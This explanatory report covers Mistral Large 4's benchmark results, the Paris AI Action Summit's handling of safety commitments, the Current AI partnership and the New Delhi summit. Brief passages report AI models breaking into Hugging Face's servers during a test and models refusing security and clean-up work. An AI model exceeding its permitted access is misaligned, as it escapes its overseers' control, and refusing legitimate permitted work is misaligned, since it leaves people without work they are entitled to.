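Mistral released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token, or chunk of text.

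The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an Intelligence Index that covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Mistral's Large 4 scores 26 on the current version, tenth of the 23 models in the comparison described in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 when the new version came out in late October (Le Fil IA, *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points*, 2026). Mistral's own documentation ranks Large 4 first among Western open-weight models and behind the leading Chinese ones.

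*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that the preview scored 38 on the previous version of the index, behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but ahead of everything else from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis then changed the index so that 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers, which makes it harder for developers to train towards them. The preview's score fell to 25. Eleven other models with published or promised weights lost similar amounts, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not lose a point.

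Large 4 does better at coding. Mistral said that three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback, had raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. That tied it with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which until then had been widely seen as the best open model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). After the extra training, the finished model is only one point above the preview on the overall index.

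Mistral also reports the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then fixing it. Maier notes that several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral's lead therefore reflects those developers' safety policies as much as its own skill, though the result is still useful to a security team that needs the work done.

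Artificial Analysis found that the preview version of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called this the model's biggest flaw. The finished version uses fewer tokens, which should narrow the gap.

### Champion or also-ran?

No other European developer has a better claim to be called a champion. Mistral has the best model from outside the two leading countries, trained it on far less computing power than its rivals use, and has grown from about 15 people to 1,000 in three years. But it has fallen well short of being the rival to OpenAI that Macron presented to television viewers. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) calls its political role "oversized" for such a young company. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française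 Mistral AI ?* describes its retreat from direct competitor to specialist in digital sovereignty, and blames a shortage of computing power and funds.

The specialist business may be the better one. In June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that customers in banking, manufacturing and health care now ask first about continuity of service, and nobody can switch off a model a customer has already downloaded. A bank worried about losing access may be better served by a downloaded model that scores 26 than by one that scores 58 but could be suspended.

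The same argument also helps Mistral's Chinese competitors. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July, Anthropic's models refused much of the clean-up work, so Hugging Face's team turned to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral answers that Chinese models could face export controls of their own, or could have been altered to leak a customer's secrets. Its advantage over them is therefore mostly trust, plus any lead it can keep in coding.

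Mistral itself is only partly independent of the United States. American venture capital firms held less than 30% of its shares in May 2026, and Mensch told the deputies that he turns down offers to buy the company and intends to list it on a stock exchange. Nvidia's chips would be harder to replace than American capital. Nvidia, also a shareholder, supplies the chips for both Bruyères-le-Châtel and the Microsoft contract. An American order could not affect the copies of Large 4 that customers have already downloaded, but it could stop the chip deliveries that Mistral needs to train a successor.

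## Did the summit move away from AI safety, and what did it offer instead?

The Paris summit inherited two unfinished pieces of safety work from the earlier summits: a set of promises by AI companies and a scientific report. The French organisers featured neither on the main stage.

### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul, sixteen AI developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Mistral among them, alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks from its models and setting thresholds beyond which it would consider those risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, the details were due before the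 summit in France.

Many of the companies met that deadline, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. None of them presented its framework in Paris, and they used their stage time to show new products. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, blames the organisers, whose programme had no session for following up on the promises.

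Mistral had promised to publish a safety framework by the summit, but it missed the deadline, and France still used the summit to promote the company. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks these frameworks. In late 2025 its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve, and named Mistral among six companies that had signed the commitments but published none. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral still had not published one by June 2026.

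The index also ranked Mistral last of nine developers, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Mistral did not answer its survey, so the score partly reflects how little the company discloses. But Mistral's lack of a framework is a fact, and METR's list also shows it.

Mistral ranks Mistral Large 4 among the world's five best models for cybersecurity, so it is harder for the company to argue, as it could have in early 2025, that its models are too weak to need elaborate thresholds. Before releasing the weights in October 2026, Mistral had security specialists and state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. This was a serious precaution, but the Seoul commitments also require a company to say in advance which test results would stop a release. Deciding this matters more for an open-weight model because its release can't be undone.

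### The scientists' report

At Bletchley, governments had agreed to support a scientific review of advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. The interim version came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The full International AI Safety Report, by about 100 experts, followed a week before the Paris summit. It covered the possibility that general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or escape human control.

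The organisers put the summit's main scientific report in a side event while company executives spoke on the main stage, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The same article says that Bouverot had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoted "Science, not Science Fiction".

### What the statement says

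The summit's final statement has six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. The English text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has one paragraph on safety, three sentences long. In it, the signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

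Information integrity, roughly the problem of false or manipulated content, is the only specific risk in that paragraph. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, cite Bengio's report, or set a date for checking the Seoul commitments. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, Georgetown University professor Mark MacCarthy (2025) recalls that the Bletchley declaration had warned of "catastrophic" harm and of problems in controlling AI.

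A footnote in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), limits the text to civilian uses of AI, following the practice of earlier summits. This explains why the text omits military AI but not why it has other gaps, since a criminal could misuse an ordinary commercial model to help make a weapon.

The first published list has 60 signatories: 58 states, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action later counted 63. The Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories and Seoul's had 11, but the Paris text was much weaker on safety. Jessica Galissaire, of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, knew from other negotiations that this often happens when so many countries look for a common denominator. She told Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, that they end up with "a very weak statement,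 or even platitudes".

### Two refusals and a speech

The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. The US government gave no exact reason. According to CSIS, Washington reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

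Campos and Touzet read Britain's refusal as a possible defence of the Bletchley agenda. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, though some saw the change as a retreat. The Paris statement left out severe risks, including those weapons and cyberattacks, so Britain's stated objection was at least consistent with its policy.

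JD Vance opened his first foreign speech as US vice president by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that the future of AI would "not be won by handwringing about safety". He warned that hasty legislation could kill the technology. He also criticised two EU laws, saying that the Digital Services Act pushed American companies towards censorship and that the data protection regulation burdened small firms. The United States would work with partners, he said, but not with authoritarian governments that use AI for censorship and surveillance. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke.

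Vance's speech did more than any French document to establish the idea that the Paris summit had dropped safety. Macron was not responsible for the speech, and the US would probably have taken the same line at a summit with "Safety" in its name. But the speech suited the programme Macron had set up. Vance said he liked the summit's "deregulatory flavor", which Müller and Spielkamp noted with some dismay in *AI Action Summit in Paris*.

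### Two kinds of critic

One group thought the summit had neglected the most severe risks. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* quoted a post on X in which Bengio said that the science called for world leaders to take major risks far more seriously and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. His institute had urged countries not to sign. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft's omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

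Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity", but safety was only part of his complaint. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he asked the next summit to prioritise three subjects: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced models, and the effect on jobs and the economy. The first would help American developers, including his own company. He was more specific than most critics about security, asking governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure risks such as cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, with outside evaluators taking part.

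The other group cared more about power and present harms. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accused European leaders of copying the American belief in ever bigger models. They refused to join the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched at the summit with two UN agencies, because its founding document had no enforceable obligations. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute wanted more attention given to existing harms, poorer countries' access to computing power, and those countries' terms of trade with large technology companies. Christy Hoffman, head of the union federation UNI Global Union, warned that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years.

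A return to the Bletchley agenda would not have satisfied many of these critics. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group, objects that the summits' voluntary commitments focus on a narrow set of future risks and say little about labour, competition or children's safety. It also argues that such commitments create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. The record on safety frameworks offers some support for this second argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published frameworks and then weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

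### The case for Paris

The organisers' best defence is that Bletchley was limited to about 100 people from 30 countries, whereas Paris had more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. Many of the newcomers worried less about losing control of AI than about not having access to it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". A summit that discussed only frontier models would have given the newcomers little reason to come.

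Safety work also took place around the summit. For seven months beforehand, officials from 29 states met technology companies and civil society groups in a working group on AI governance. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, lists safety frameworks among its subjects. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held a conference that week, and other side events dealt with loss of human control. Bengio spoke at many of these events. ROOST, a project to build free online safety tools, was one of the summit's own announcements. Rob Reich of Stanford, otherwise a harsh critic of the summit, called it a bright spot.

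France had also just created INESIA, a national institute that brings together existing public bodies to evaluate AI systems and their security. This is evidence against the claim that the French state had lost interest in safety. An institute that tests models can do more for safety than a paragraph in a communiqué, though the summit's communiqué did not mention INESIA.

Some commentators welcomed the change of subject. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote, wanted policy to follow "science, not science fiction". Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations, even if the official results were not tangible. MacCarthy called fears of human extinction a distraction and hoped the summit would marginalise them for good.

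But MacCarthy's argument does not justify the statement. He wanted governments to concentrate on AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons, runs disinformation campaigns or carries out cyberattacks, and the statement covers only disinformation, and only in general terms. Cyberattacks by AI have since become much harder to dismiss as speculation. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance.

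The documents therefore support a narrower charge than "abandonment". CSIS wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official texts, which is not literally true. Transformer claimed that Paris ignored the Seoul promises "entirely", but one sentence in the documents does note them. The organisers kept the vocabulary of safety but dropped the follow-up. A session for companies to present their frameworks and Bengio to present his report would have taken perhaps two hours of a two-day programme. France could have held one without giving up its wider agenda or losing any guests.

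### Current AI

The main new initiative in public-interest AI (data, tools and models built for general benefit and shared openly) was Current AI, a partnership launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names the core partners as the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. The release does not list each partner's pledge. Kahn (2025) reports in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* that the partnership hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

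Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, ran the AI Collaborative and was also France's envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. He told Kahn that the bottleneck for public projects was data rather than computing power. Much of the information needed to study cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet, and governments often hold it in forms that outsiders cannot use. Current AI would pay for opening such datasets while protecting privacy. It would also support open-source tools and small models for particular tasks, which use less energy and are easier to check for bias. Its third area of work, accountability, covers audits of AI systems and public involvement in decisions about them.

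AlgorithmWatch disliked most of the summit's announcements but welcomed Current AI. The partnership's work on audits overlaps with AI safety, but it was mainly a response to a different problem, the concentration of AI in a few companies. That makes Google's place among the funders a little awkward. Macron also had an industrial purpose, since he said the partnership would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe", and Arthur Mensch of Mistral was one of its official champions. The $400 million was about a third of one per cent of the investment Macron had announced two days earlier.

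Ayah Bdeir, an engineer with a long record in open-source technology, became Current AI's chief executive in January 2026, and Tisné now chairs the organisation. In February, Bdeir presented its first joint product at the AI summit in New Delhi. The product is a handheld device that runs AI models without an internet connection, so it works in remote places and keeps users' data on the device. Current AI built it in five or six weeks with Bhashini, India's public programme for language technology.

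The demonstration application is for people with impaired vision. The user takes a picture and asks about it in one of more than 22 languages. One model turns the speech into text, a second translates it into English, and a language model uses the picture to answer. The device then translates the answer back and reads it aloud. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) records that the application correctly identified Twix, Milky Way and KitKat wrappers on a table.

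Getting this to run on a handheld machine is useful engineering. Bhashini's team said it had compressed the models without losing accuracy, but a few questions about chocolate bars are not enough to show that. A more basic limitation is that the device translates questions into English. Speakers at the session worried that AI trained on Western material misinterprets other cultures, and one described a young woman in Jharkhand who knew that an insect labelled as a pest was good for the plants. Translating an answer into her language would not correct that kind of mistake.

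The device is also a small result for a partnership with $400 million behind it. Bdeir called it the "first collaborative build", and it was still a prototype in early 2026, a year after the launch. Digital Watch's account of the session gives no figure for money raised since Paris or for grants to other projects. The only sum in it is $110,000 from Bhashini for a competition to develop uses for the device. Current AI's progress towards $2.5 billion is therefore unclear.

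### Did New Delhi restore safety to the agenda?

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* lists "safety and trust" as one of seven themes, so safety ranked about as high as it had in Paris. The final declaration calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational but contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Initially, 86 countries and two international organisations supported the declaration, and the total later passed 90.

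This time the United States, Britain and China all signed. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) treats the American signature as part of a global shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation. That seems right, because the Trump administration had not accepted the Bletchley agenda and the declaration did not require it to. The change is also visible in the names of the pledges. Companies in Seoul had signed Frontier AI *Safety* Commitments, but Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* reported that the two voluntary pledges in India were the Frontier AI *Impact* Commitments.

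Amodei's request for a summit with security risks at the top of its agenda therefore went unmet. But Nidhi Singh (2026), of the research centre Carnegie India, considered it an achievement that New Delhi had made development a legitimate organising principle for cooperation on AI, rather than something to take up after safety.

Legislators have given Amodei more of what he wanted. The Future of Life Institute's index cites laws in California and New York that require large developers to describe, in a safety framework, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice, which Mistral has signed, also calls on developers of the riskiest models to set measurable thresholds. The index links the fuller frameworks that several companies published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe. The deadline set in Seoul, by contrast, carried no penalty,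 and Mistral missed it.
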